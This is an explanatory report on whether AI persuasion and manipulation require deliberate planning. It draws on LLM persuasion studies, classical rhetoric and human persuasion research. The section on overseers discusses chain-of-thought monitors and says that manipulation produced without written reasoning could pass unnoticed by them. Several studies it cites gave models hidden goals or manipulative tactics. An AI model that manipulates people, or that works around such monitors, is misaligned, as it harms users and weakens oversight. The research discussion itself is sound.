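# Whether AI persuasion and manipulation depend on explicit deliberative planning

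## What the question asks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's opinions in conversation, and sometimes their behaviour. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers train it on a vast body of human writing and then adjust it so that its replies suit the people who use it. Knowing this doesn't tell us whether a model persuades by working out in advance what to say to a particular person or simply by giving one good reply after another.

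In an invented case, a warehouse worker tells a chatbot that he has failed the first test in his evening bookkeeping course and plans to drop out. The chatbot replies that this sounds discouraging and asks why he signed up. He writes that he wants to get off night shifts. After the chatbot points out that the test counts for only a tenth of the final mark and asks whether the night shifts have got any better, he stays on the course.

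The model may have planned those two replies. Before answering, it could have produced some text for its own use, noting that the man is discouraged rather than bored, that a direct argument would make him defend his decision, and that the fact about the mark will count for more once he has given his own reason for being there. It may also have had no plan. Developers train these models on writing full of tutors, friends and advice columnists who meet discouragement with a question and follow the answer with a fact. A model that has learned this pattern can produce the question and then the fact simply because each fits at that point in the conversation. The man reads the same words either way, so no one can tell from the transcript alone whether there was a plan.

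### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what a person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense, which covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Telling the man what the test is really worth is an example. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement of the reasons by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. If the chatbot had falsely told him that the college never readmits people who drop out, it would have manipulated him into the same decision.

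Writers use the word "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. A more practical difficulty than this difference in labels is that real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client then exercises more, an observer cannot tell from that change alone whether the health evidence or the shaming caused it.

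This question depends more than most on whether manipulation requires intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) count a system as having intent if it can be understood as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. If the two are combined, manipulation requires planning by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate.

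There are good reasons not to define manipulation as requiring conscious intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and may be unaware of having that aim. It also retells Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. The encyclopedia's closest case to chatbots is an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. The algorithm could come to influence people in ways that they would call manipulation if a human had chosen them.

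El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output avoids the problem because it depends on how the output is likely to influence the person, not on how the model produced it. That makes it the better definition for an empirical question. Although Akbulut and colleagues use the word "deliberately", even they measure a model's tendency to manipulate by counting manipulative cues in its output.

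### Four things that go by the name of planning

Deliberative planning means considering possible moves and the listener's likely responses, and choosing what to say on that basis. Researchers use "planning" and related words for at least four different things, some of which involve much less than this.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the easiest form of deliberation to observe. It is text that a model produces before its reply in order to work something out. Developers train reasoning models to produce such text at length. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, this training typically rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through its contribution to that answer. Written reasoning need not be planning. A model may use it to check a date or add up a bill, and it becomes a plan for persuading someone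 only when it considers the listener and what they might do next. It is also hard to remove completely. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. Flagship models, they add, no longer let users switch reasoning off. An experimental condition labelled "no reasoning" may therefore contain a fair amount of it.

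A network can also look ahead without writing anything down. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output, and implicit when it exists only in the hidden activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to the next word. The usual example is rhyme. Researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude gets from a line of verse ending in "grab it" to a second line ending in "rabbit". VentureBeat reported that Claude identified possible rhymes before it began the second line, though the researchers had expected it to go word by word without much forethought. Looking ahead to the end of a line is much simpler than planning how to persuade someone over six messages, but it does show that a model may be looking ahead even when it writes no reasoning.

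Sometimes the strategy comes from outside the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave their chatbots one of eight prompts. One told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, another to draw out the person's views before arguing, and another only to be as persuasive as it could. When a model draws out a person's views first because its prompt says to, whoever wrote the prompt has done at least part of the planning. In one condition of a study by Akbulut and colleagues, the prompt named manipulative tactics for the model to use. In another, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal, named no manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive, so if the model used such tactics, the prompt had not asked for them.

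Training can also supply a strategy, and it is then harder to say whether the system is planning deliberatively. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's belief. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift belief the most. Choosing a reply by its likely effect on the listener very nearly meets the definition of deliberative planning, though only one turn ahead. But the chatbot that wrote the replies did not choose among them, and the procedure does not require it to write out a plan.

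In the most demanding sense, planning means having a plan that covers many turns and changes with the listener's answers. A persuader with such a plan asks the warehouse worker why he enrolled so that it can use his answer later, and it has another reply ready in case he says his boss made him. This requires a listener model, which represents what he knows, believes and wants, and theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Using that ability to plan how to change someone's beliefs or desires is called planning theory of mind.

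Adapting to a person's answers does not by itself prove a plan of this kind. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a chatbot's manipulative strategies can adjust to a user's replies in real time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on a person, its behaviour would seem to result from planning. That is too loose a test for this report, because a model that learned in training to meet hesitation with reassurance will adapt every time a user hesitates, and it can do so without representing anything beyond its next message.

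### Three ways to depend on it

"Depend" is also a loose word. Planning might be necessary, so that without it the chatbot could not persuade the man to stay in school. It might only help, so that out of a hundred such students, more stay when the model plans, but some stay anyway. Or a plan might appear in the written reasoning even though the model would have produced equally effective replies without it.

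Whether planning is necessary for persuasion, whether it helps, and whether it is present are separate questions that need different evidence. A single clear case of persuasion without planning is enough to show that planning isn't necessary, at least for that kind of persuasion. Showing that planning helps requires comparing persuaders that differ in planning and in as little else as possible. This is hard because a model that reasons first may also write longer or better-informed replies. Finding a plan in a model's reasoning shows only that planning was present.

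Korbak and colleagues make a similar distinction about written reasoning in general. Models need to think out loud to complete some tasks, while on others they only tend to do so. They concede that it is unclear how much of the success so far in catching misbehaviour by reading models' reasoning comes from the need and how much from the tendency.

Researchers also have to specify which sense of planning a result concerns. Suppose an experiment shows that a chatbot persuades just as well with its written reasoning removed. The network may still have planned ahead internally, without writing the plan out, and the prompt may already have contained a strategy.

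### How researchers measure a change of mind

In most experiments, people answer the same questions twice. Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults rate their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and then rate the same statements again. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

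The control group accounts for changes in ratings that would happen without the chatbot. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the people who talked to the chatbot finish at 52 while the control group finishes at 43. The chatbot group rose 12 percentage points and the control group rose 3, so the chatbot's effect is 9 points. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

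The measured effect of persuasion depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side, so their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written information. An effect measured that way is not directly comparable with one measured against people who received no persuasion.

The choice of units also affects how large an effect seems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much bigger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives an even wider range of figures for a single result. One open conversation with an AI assistant moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard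 deviation measures how widely people's answers differ), which is 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers reduced the answers to support or opposition, they estimated a shift in votes of 21 percentage points.

### The listener's thinking is a separate matter

In psychology's dual-process theories, how persuasion works depends on how much the listener thinks, so these theories don't answer the question about the persuader's planning. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, which is called the central route. People who are unwilling or unable to do so rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments, which is called the peripheral route.

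How much a persuader plans is separate from how much the listener thinks. An advertiser can spend months planning a jingle that people will hardly think about, and a friend can make a sound argument on the spur of the moment that someone thinks about for a week. So evidence that chatbots persuade through facts or flattery shows what works on listeners, but not whether anyone or anything planned it.

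The persuader's reasoning and the listener's are especially easy to confuse when both are language models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade one another and varied reasoning separately in each role. Only the persuader's reasoning bears on whether persuasion depends on planning, because the listener's reasoning bears on resistance to persuasion.

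### Why it matters to overseers

Some developers and safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by having an automated monitor read a model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this works only if, whenever a harmful act requires reasoning, the incriminating part appears in the text in a form the monitor can read. A monitor could therefore detect manipulation that a model has to plan in writing. But if a model can manipulate people just by responding fluently, its written reasoning may show nothing suspicious, or there may be none, and overseers would have to examine the replies and their effects on people. Korbak and colleagues, who recommend this kind of monitoring, think many of the most severe risks probably do require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding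 detection, such as sabotage, but they leave open whether the most serious harms in general require it.

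## When planning should help a persuader

### Knack or art

Greek writers were arguing in the fourth century BC over whether a good persuader has to understand why persuasion works. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates calls rhetoric, the skill of persuasive speech, a knack rather than an art. He compares it to cookery, because a cook can please people without being able to explain why the food pleases them. He accepts that the knack works, and says that if a cook and a doctor had to convince an audience of children which of them knew more about food, the doctor would starve. His complaint is partly moral, since he thinks rhetoric, like cookery, aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. But his point about explanation also bears on planning, because a speaker who can't say why an argument works has little to go on when choosing one for an unfamiliar listener.

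In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treats persuasion as an art but concedes a good deal to Socrates. He writes that ordinary people argue and defend themselves either at random or from practice and acquired habit, and that some of them succeed. Finding out why they succeed is the business of an art. The speakers may therefore work from habit without understanding why they succeed, while only someone who studies them does.

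In *The Works & Fragments*, Alcidamas advises speakers to plan their arguments and structure beforehand but improvise the words. He says a speaker tied to a script can't easily use an argument that comes up during the trial, and may carry on after the listeners have had enough, since it is hard, perhaps impossible, to foresee how long a speech they will put up with. He also says that people who wrote speeches for the courts imitated the looser style of improvisers, because polish made listeners suspicious. A speech that sounded spontaneous might therefore have been written out in full.

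The Roman teacher Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), calls improvisation "the crown of all our study". Trials seldom go as expected, and an advocate who has written a reply to one argument may have to answer another. Quintilian compares the fluency this takes to a juggler's knack, but says the knack is useful only to someone who has first learned the art of speaking, so that what is done without reasoning still rests on reason. He also expects speakers to prepare what comes next while they are talking, and says that even a practised improviser should take a few minutes to think before starting.

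Quintilian's good improviser therefore draws on both planning during the speech and a strategy learned beforehand. Someone who plans during a conversation works out what to say to that particular listener as they talk. Any reasoning behind a learned strategy was done earlier, by the speaker in practice or by the people the speaker learned from.

### Planning, prediction and habit

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, give a modern account of the same distinction. They argue that psychologists have mostly studied theory of mind as a way to predict what people will do, although people also use it to change what others do. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck that he thinks is in the north lot, but it has moved to the south lot. To predict that he will walk north, his friend Grace only needs to have noticed that he always goes where he last saw the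 truck.

Sending him south is harder, because she has to know what causes him to go there. Suppose Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. His choice of door then predicts where he will go, but urging him to use the south door wouldn't send him south, because he would walk out and turn north. Telling him to look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck and realize it was there.

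Ho and colleagues define planning as using a causal model of this kind to simulate the results of different actions, then choosing the action with the highest expected value. Habit means doing whatever has tended to work best in the past, with no model of what will happen next. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may come to use the phrase more often around him without thinking about his mind.

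Habit is enough when a situation resembles earlier ones, and Ho and colleagues think it plausibly accounts for a large proportion of everyday influence. Planning is slow and effortful because the planner has to generate and compare many possible actions. It is most useful when the goal is new or a new constraint rules out the usual action. Suppose Grace has to get Harold to the truck without their officemate Luke finding out where it is. She might announce that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold would want one and Luke wouldn't. This is manipulation, though kindly meant, because it deceives Harold. Grace is unlikely to come up with this by habit if she has never been in this position. By contrast, people use flattery and false urgency so often that a persuader can easily pick them up as habits.

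The theory needs care when applied to a language model, because a language model can choose actions by prediction alone. Ho and colleagues argue that a purely predictive model can't be used to choose actions, because knowing that two things go together doesn't reveal what would happen if someone changed one of them. That is true of a model that predicts Harold, but a language model has learned from text in which people persuade one another, so it can also predict Grace. It can compute what a skilled persuader would write next and send that as its reply. The reply can benefit from the original writers' planning without the model repeating any of it, but it will go wrong where their situation differed from the present one in a way that matters.

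Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call the two abilities causal and associative theory of mind. A persuader with the associative kind has learned which cues go with which behaviour. One with the causal kind understands that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and can use this to work out what effect a remark would have. Someone trying to talk a friend into a vegan diet might find out whether the friend cares about animals or the environment, or spends a lot of time cooking, and argue accordingly. Moore and colleagues point out that in open conversation a model can also succeed without reasoning this way, by using memorised arguments or standard rhetorical techniques, or by telling people facts they hadn't heard.

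Goals-plans-action theory, which the communication researcher James Dillard set out in 1990, seems to give planning a larger role. Feng (2014) explains in *A Critical Review of the Primary/Secondary Goal Framework* that a speaker has a primary goal, such as borrowing a friend's car, and secondary goals that limit how to pursue it, such as keeping the friend. The speaker weighs these goals, decides whether to say anything, settles on a plan, carries it out, and weighs the goals again after seeing the response. When the reasons for and against speaking are about equal, the speaker probably looks for a plan before deciding whether to speak.

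A persuader with several goals has reason to plan, because the bluntest way to ask for a friend's car may damage the friendship. In *Primary and secondary goals in the production of interpersonal influence messages* (1989), Dillard and two colleagues identified five kinds of secondary goal, which include living up to one's own standards, behaving appropriately and avoiding too much anxiety. Feng describes a 1998 study in which Wilson and colleagues had 303 students write what they would say in various situations. Students asking a favour worried about seeming lazy, and those giving advice worried about seeming nosy. Planning may also increase with the stakes. In a Purdue University dissertation on employees who advise their supervisors, Shi found that people had more anticipatory thoughts when their main goal was more important to them.

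Even so, a "plan" in Dillard's theory can involve much less than deliberative planning. According to Feng, speakers often weigh their goals without being aware of it because face-to-face talk moves so fast. They may also retrieve a plan from memory instead of creating one, so someone who always asks for favours in the same way still has a plan. Similarly, Hobbs and Evans (1980) propose in *Conversation As Planned Behavior*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can view people in conversation as using planning mechanisms much like those of artificial intelligence. A description in terms of goals and plans may fit a conversation well even if neither person looked ahead.

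### A conversation as a sequence of choices

An invented example shows how much looking ahead can help a persuader. The persuader wants to raise people's support for a new tram line, measured from 0 to 100. Half of the listeners drive to work and half cycle, but the persuader can't tell who does which. Arguing that the tram will leave more room for cars raises a driver's support by 10 points and lowers a cyclist's by 10. Arguing that it will take a lane away from cars does the opposite. Saying that fares will be low raises everyone's support by 3. Asking someone how they get to work doesn't change their support, but it reveals whether they drive or cycle.

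To keep the sums simple, suppose that the effects add up, that an argument works as well the second time as the first, and that the persuader can't see how an argument has gone down. The persuader has two turns. One that always makes the best immediate move compares the options like this:

- Either argument about cars gains 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time, so it averages 0.
- The question gains 0.
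- The argument about fares gains 3.

It therefore talks about fares, faces the same choice on the second turn, and talks about fares again, for a total of 6. A persuader that looks one turn further ahead asks the question, gains nothing at first, then makes the right argument and gains 10. It scores 4 points more because it gives up an immediate gain to learn which argument to make.

Small changes to the example can remove that advantage. If the argument about fares were worth more than 5 points, making it twice would gain more than asking. With only one turn left, asking gains nothing, while the argument about fares still gains 3. If the listener has already mentioned driving to work, the persuader has no reason to ask and can gain 20 by making the right argument twice. Even if the listener mentions it only in reply to the argument about fares, a persuader that never looks ahead gains 3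 and then 10, for a total of 13, which is more than it would have gained by asking.

A persuader also has less need to find out which arguments to leave out when a badly chosen one does less harm. If the wrong argument about cars did no harm, the persuader could make both arguments and gain 10 every time without asking anything.

The question is also worth less when the persuader can guess the answer or can't trust it. If three listeners in four were drivers, making the drivers' argument twice would average 10, the same as asking. If the answer misled the persuader one time in five, asking would average only 6, no better than talking about fares twice.

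### The same score without looking ahead

A persuader also gains 10 if it always opens by asking how people get to work and then makes the argument that goes with the answer. It follows a strategy it learned beforehand, without considering what the answer might be or comparing the question with other options.

It could have learned the strategy by copying canvassers who ask before they argue, or by trial and error if the feedback came at the end of each conversation. Once it had learned which argument suits which answer, conversations that opened with the question would end 10 points up, compared with 6 for those spent on fares. If it got feedback on each message separately, it would learn to skip the question, because asking gains nothing by itself.

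The same goes for Hackenburg and colleagues' system, which sends whichever draft reply a second model scores highest. The system will talk about fares if the scores predict only the immediate change in belief. If they predict the listener's final belief, it can choose the question without simulating the second turn.

The difference between planning and habit appears when the situation changes. This table shows the average gain for each kind of persuader:

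| Situation | Makes the best immediate move | Always asks first | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns, as described | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Argument about fares worth 6 points | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| One turn only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Listener says at the outset how they travel | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Only the persuader that looks ahead does as well as possible in every row. Someone who saw only the first row couldn't tell it from the persuader that always asks, so asking a question and using the answer doesn't prove deliberation.

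Habits can also be subtler than this one. A persuader might learn not to ask what the listener has already said, and not to ask when time is short. Ho and colleagues say that expertise in any field consists largely of habits finely tuned to context. With enough exceptions, a habit will match planning everywhere except in situations unlike any the persuader has met. Researchers may struggle to find such situations for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, or to be sure that they have found one. Ho and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether someone who has influenced another person used theory of mind or habit.

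### What each view predicts

If persuasion depends on planning during the conversation, persuaders should be more effective when they have time to think. The benefit should be largest when they have to find out what the listener wants and when the wrong argument does harm. If persuasion rests mainly on strategies learned beforehand, time to think should add little even in those cases, provided the situation is familiar. Under both views, the benefit should be small for a single message to a stranger, where there is nothing to find out and no later turn to prepare for. Finding no benefit from reasoning in such an experiment is therefore only weak evidence for one view over the other.

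Hiding the listener's wishes is a better test. Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames in which the persuader either sees what the other player knows and values or has to find out by asking. In the harder version, they argue, a persuader must ask, simulate how each disclosure would change the other player's mind, and judge when it knows enough to act. A persuader that can plan should manage both versions, while one that can't may do well only when it is given the information, unless it has already learned to ask.

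With human persuaders, researchers can also interfere with planning directly. Ho and colleagues note that planning suffers when people have something else to keep in mind. If persuasion depends on planning, people should be less persuasive when they have to remember a string of digits while they talk. The effect should be much smaller if persuasion depends on well-practised habits.

The two views differ most when the goal changes. As Ho and colleagues point out, a habit persists even after a person has stopped wanting the result it brings. Suppose the persuader in the tram example must suddenly lower support for the line. A persuader that plans can ask how the listener travels and then, on its first attempt, choose an argument that this listener will dislike. One that works from habit will ask the same question, make the argument that suits the answer, and raise support by 10 points. A language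 model might pass this test without planning, because its training data includes arguments on both sides of most public questions. A convincing version would therefore need a goal that people have seldom written about.

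## Human persuaders: preparation, intuition and rapport

Researchers have seldom tested the effect of planning by itself on human persuaders, although they can ask people whether they prepared, give one group time to plan, or give everyone the same script. Studies of salespeople, negotiators, police interviewers, counsellors and political canvassers come from separate fields, and many measure things that only accompany planning, such as how well a persuader understands the other person. The studies still give some idea of how much a persuader has to work out during the conversation and how much they can settle beforehand.

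### Plans that meet resistance

The communication researcher Charles Berger and two colleagues reported in *When a Lot of Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (1989) that people with more complex plans spoke less fluently when the person they were trying to persuade resisted. Berger's explanation was that a speaker who has prepared several alternatives has to choose among them while the other person waits.

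Listeners tend to hear hesitation as a lack of confidence or knowledge, so it could make a speaker less persuasive. But a speaker who stumbles for a moment may be finding a better argument. Because the experiments measured fluency, we can't tell from them whether the people with complex plans would have persuaded more listeners by planning less.

Berger also studied which parts of a failed message people revise. In *Communication Failure and Plan Adaptation: If at First You Don't Succeed, Say It Louder and Slower* (1993), he and a colleague had people give directions to someone who then said they hadn't understood. Most speakers repeated the same route and changed only their delivery. Berger called the general pattern the hierarchy principle. After a failure, people first change delivery details, which takes little effort, and change the structure or content of the message only if they have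 to.

Giving directions isn't persuasion, and repeating a route more clearly is often sensible. Still, if persuaders behave the same way, they replan less than the theory of planning predicts. In the tram example, a persuader whose argument about fares got a shrug from a driver would repeat it more emphatically, when they could have asked how the driver gets to work.

Negotiators have more time and more reason to prepare than most persuaders. Neil Rackham and John Carlisle compared skilled and average negotiators in *The Effective Negotiator* (1978), counting people as skilled if both sides rated them as effective and their agreements had lasted. The skilled negotiators spent about as long on planning as the average ones, but considered about five possible outcomes for each issue, where the average negotiators considered between two and three. Average negotiators also tended to plan the order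 in which they would raise their points, while skilled negotiators prepared each issue so that they could take it up at any time.

The skilled negotiators prepared a stock of options and chose among them at the table, much as Alcidamas told speakers to prepare their arguments and improvise the words. But the comparison between skilled and average negotiators is only observational. People who negotiate well may find it easier to think of outcomes, in which case making an average negotiator list five of them wouldn't help much.

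Research on selling focuses more on what happens during the conversation. In the 1980s the marketing researcher Barton Weitz and his colleagues introduced the term "adaptive selling" for changing one's approach during a sales conversation, or from one customer to the next, in response to what one learns about the situation. *Salesperson Adaptive Selling Behavior and Customer Orientation* (Franke and Park, 2006) combined results from 155 samples with more than 31,000 salespeople. Those who adapted more performed better by their own ratings, their managers' ratings and objective measures such as sales.

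The usual measure of adaptive selling is a questionnaire in which salespeople describe how flexible they are. Someone who has learned to talk about price to one sort of customer and comfort to another can truthfully report being flexible, even if they plan nothing during the conversation. Studies of how salespeople say they prefer to think are also inconclusive. Some found that both deliberative and intuitive styles were linked to better sales, while a 2014 study by Locander and colleagues found a direct link only for the deliberative style.

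### First impressions in a mattress shop

A more informative study measured what salespeople knew about a customer before either spoke. Hall, Ahearne and Sujan (2015), in *The Importance of Starting Right*, followed 48 salespeople at 15 mattress shops through 330 first meetings with customers. The shops had glass fronts, so staff could watch people park and walk in.

Before each conversation, the customer ranked six needs by importance: brand, feel, financing, price, the right to return the mattress, and the quality of service. The salesperson guessed the ranking. Both repeated this after the conversation, which lasted 34 minutes on average. The researchers added up how far apart the two rankings were on each need and turned the total into a score from 0 to 18, with 18 for a perfect guess. Someone ranking the needs at random would average 6.3. The salespeople averaged about 9.1 before the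 conversation, so they had learned something by looking at the customer through the window, though their guesses were still far from perfect.

Each extra point of accuracy in the first guess was associated with about 26% higher odds of a sale and $78 more spent. Hall and colleagues attribute about $17 of the $78 to the first mattress shown, because salespeople who guessed well were more likely to start with one that suited the customer's preferred brand, feel and budget. Each extra point of accuracy after the conversation was associated with another $54. Salespeople did best when they were right both times. Those who replaced an accurate first impression with a less accurate one lost much of the benefit, a pattern the researchers call "wasted intuition".

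They define intuition as rapid, unconscious matching of what a person sees to patterns in memory, each linked to a course of action. If the salespeople were doing this, a good part of their success came from choosing an approach without deliberating, before they had any conversation to base a plan on.

The labels "intuitive" and "deliberative" make the evidence for this reading look stronger than it is. Hall and colleagues call the first judgement intuitive and the second deliberative because of when the salespeople made them, and they acknowledge that they didn't check whether the second involved effortful thought. Salespeople could have thought hard about the first ranking while filling in the form. By the second, they had also had half an hour to listen and ask questions, and they already knew whether the customer had bought a mattress. Extra information may therefore explain a better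 second score, and bad listening a worse one, without any difference in deliberation.

The two kinds of accuracy had different predictors. Each additional year in the job was associated with 0.2 points more accuracy in the first judgement but made no measurable difference to the second. Salespeople who described themselves as good listeners, or as focused on what customers need, were more accurate only in the second. This fits the idea that people build a skill of quick judgement through practice, separate from the skill of finding things out by asking. Accuracy of either kind can also help a seller avoid unnecessary discounts. *Saving on Discounts through Accurate Sensing* presents a salesperson's sense of how much price matters to a customer as a key to negotiating discounts, since there is little point in cutting the price for someone who mainly wants a softer bed.

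Hall and colleagues' direct evidence that deliberation can make a judgement worse comes from outside selling. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rank jams. The students' rankings correlated with those of experts at 0.55 when they only ranked the jams, and at 0.11 when they also had to give reasons. This shows that putting reasons into words can make a good judgement worse. The result may not apply to selling, however, because customers are more complicated than jams and can answer a seller's questions.

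### Imagining the listener, or asking

A persuader who plans has to predict how the listener will respond. The obvious way is to imagine being in the listener's position, but *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found that this didn't reliably help on any of the tasks it tested. The researchers first described several tests of understanding other people to 336 volunteers, and about two-thirds predicted that people who tried to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better. They then ran 24 experiments comparing people told to do this with people who did the same task without the instruction. The tasks ranged from spotting fake smiles to predicting which films a partner would like. In the experiments on predicting preferences and opinions, the instruction made no clear difference on two measures of accuracy and made people slightly worse on the third, by 0.16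 standard deviations.

Their final experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. One group used whatever method they liked. Another spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then made their predictions in a separate room.

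| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 7.6 |

Asking about every statement reduced the error by nearly two standard deviations. It helped only with the statements that the couple had discussed, so people who asked about half of them were no better than the first group on the other half. These results were likely, since the researchers had picked largely unrelated statements and hearing someone's opinion should help to predict it. It is harder to explain away the finding that imagining didn't help people who had been together for an average of ten years.

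Eyal and colleagues argue that taking someone's perspective makes people rely less on their own views, but that what they rely on instead is no more accurate. People imagine another person's view using what they already know, which limits how much planning can help a persuader. If a persuader starts with a wrong idea of what the listener wants, working through the listener's likely responses at length will produce a careful plan that doesn't suit that listener. In the tram example, looking ahead helped the persuader only because it led them to ask a question.

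Confidence was almost the same in all the groups, so those who asked seem to have hardly noticed how much better they had done. A persuader who relied on feeling alone would have no particular reason to ask. Training or a script that tells people to ask could therefore help in a way that their own planning would not.

Imagining what the other side is thinking can help a negotiator even when it doesn't make their guesses more accurate. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2008), describes an experiment in which people negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer couldn't pay the lowest price the seller would accept, but the two could still agree if they discovered that the seller would soon need a job, which the buyer could offer. When the researchers told the buyer to think about what the seller was thinking, 76% of pairs reached a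 deal, compared with 39% when they gave no such instruction.

This study comes closer than most to testing whether thinking about the listener helps a persuader, and its result favours planning. Eyal and colleagues doubt that results of this kind show better insight, because people who take the other side's perspective may just become more willing to cooperate. The instruction may also have prompted buyers to ask more questions. Eyal and colleagues also cite competitive negotiations in which perspective-taking backfired because people overestimated how selfish their opponents would be.

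Studies of children show the same skill in people who have had less time to pick up routines. Karen Bartsch and colleagues had young children choose or make up arguments to persuade a puppet whose beliefs they knew, and the older children were better at matching the argument to the belief. In *I can talk you into it*, Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) asked children between about three and eight to talk a puppet into eating broccoli or brushing its teeth. Those who did better on theory-of-mind tests came up with more arguments, even after the researchers allowed for age and verbal ability.

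These children had no script and little time to prepare, but they seem to have drawn on some understanding of what the puppet thought. So a persuader can improvise and still use a listener model. We can't tell whether the arguments would have worked, because a puppet doesn't really change its mind. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* notes that researchers have mainly judged children's persuasion by the variety and quality of their arguments, and treat both as signs that a child can see things from the other person's side. Measuring persuasion this way partly builds in a link with theory of mind. It can show that children who understand minds make more varied or better arguments, but not whether they get their way more often.

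### Mimicry and rapport

Some of what makes people persuasive may not involve arguments. People who are getting on well tend to copy each other's gestures and posture, usually without noticing. In a 1999 paper on this "chameleon effect", Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh found that people liked a stranger more when the researchers had instructed the stranger to subtly copy their movements. Rick van Baaren and colleagues reported in *Mimicry for Money* (2003) that a waitress received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders word for word.

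If copying people persuades them, it's a good example of influence without planning, because it requires no idea of what the other person thinks. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had a virtual reality figure argue for a new campus security policy. For some listeners, a computer made the figure repeat their own head movements four seconds later. For others, it replayed someone else's movements. Everyone heard the same argument, and the delayed copying was the figure's only response to any listener. Listeners found the figure that copied them more persuasive.

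The replication record is mixed, though. Joanne Hale and Antonia Hamilton published two similar virtual reality studies together in 2016. In the first, 50 people felt more rapport with virtual figures that copied their head and body movements. The second, with 40 participants and a preregistered analysis plan, found no effect on rapport or trust. All of these samples are small, so mimicry may have a modest effect that depends on the circumstances, or almost no effect. It is weak evidence that people persuade one another automatically.

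People can also copy someone on purpose. In *Chameleons Bake Bigger Pies* (2008), William Maddux and colleagues told some negotiators to mimic the other person discreetly. Two-thirds of those pairs reached a deal, compared with one in eight of the other pairs. With about 15 pairs in each group, the study probably overstates the effect. These negotiators knew what they were doing and why, so they were using a usually automatic behaviour as a deliberate tactic, though an observer at the table couldn't have told the difference.

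Rapport in the broader sense of a relationship in which people feel understood and respected has more substantial evidence behind it, from police work. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Laurence Alison and colleagues (2013) coded 418 recorded British police interviews with suspects later convicted of terrorist offences. Interviewers who showed empathy, respected the suspect's right to decide whether to talk, and adapted to what the suspect said got more cooperation, and with it more useful information. Even a little hostility or sarcasm was associated with less of both. It's unclear which caused which, because it's easier to be patient with a suspect who is already talking.

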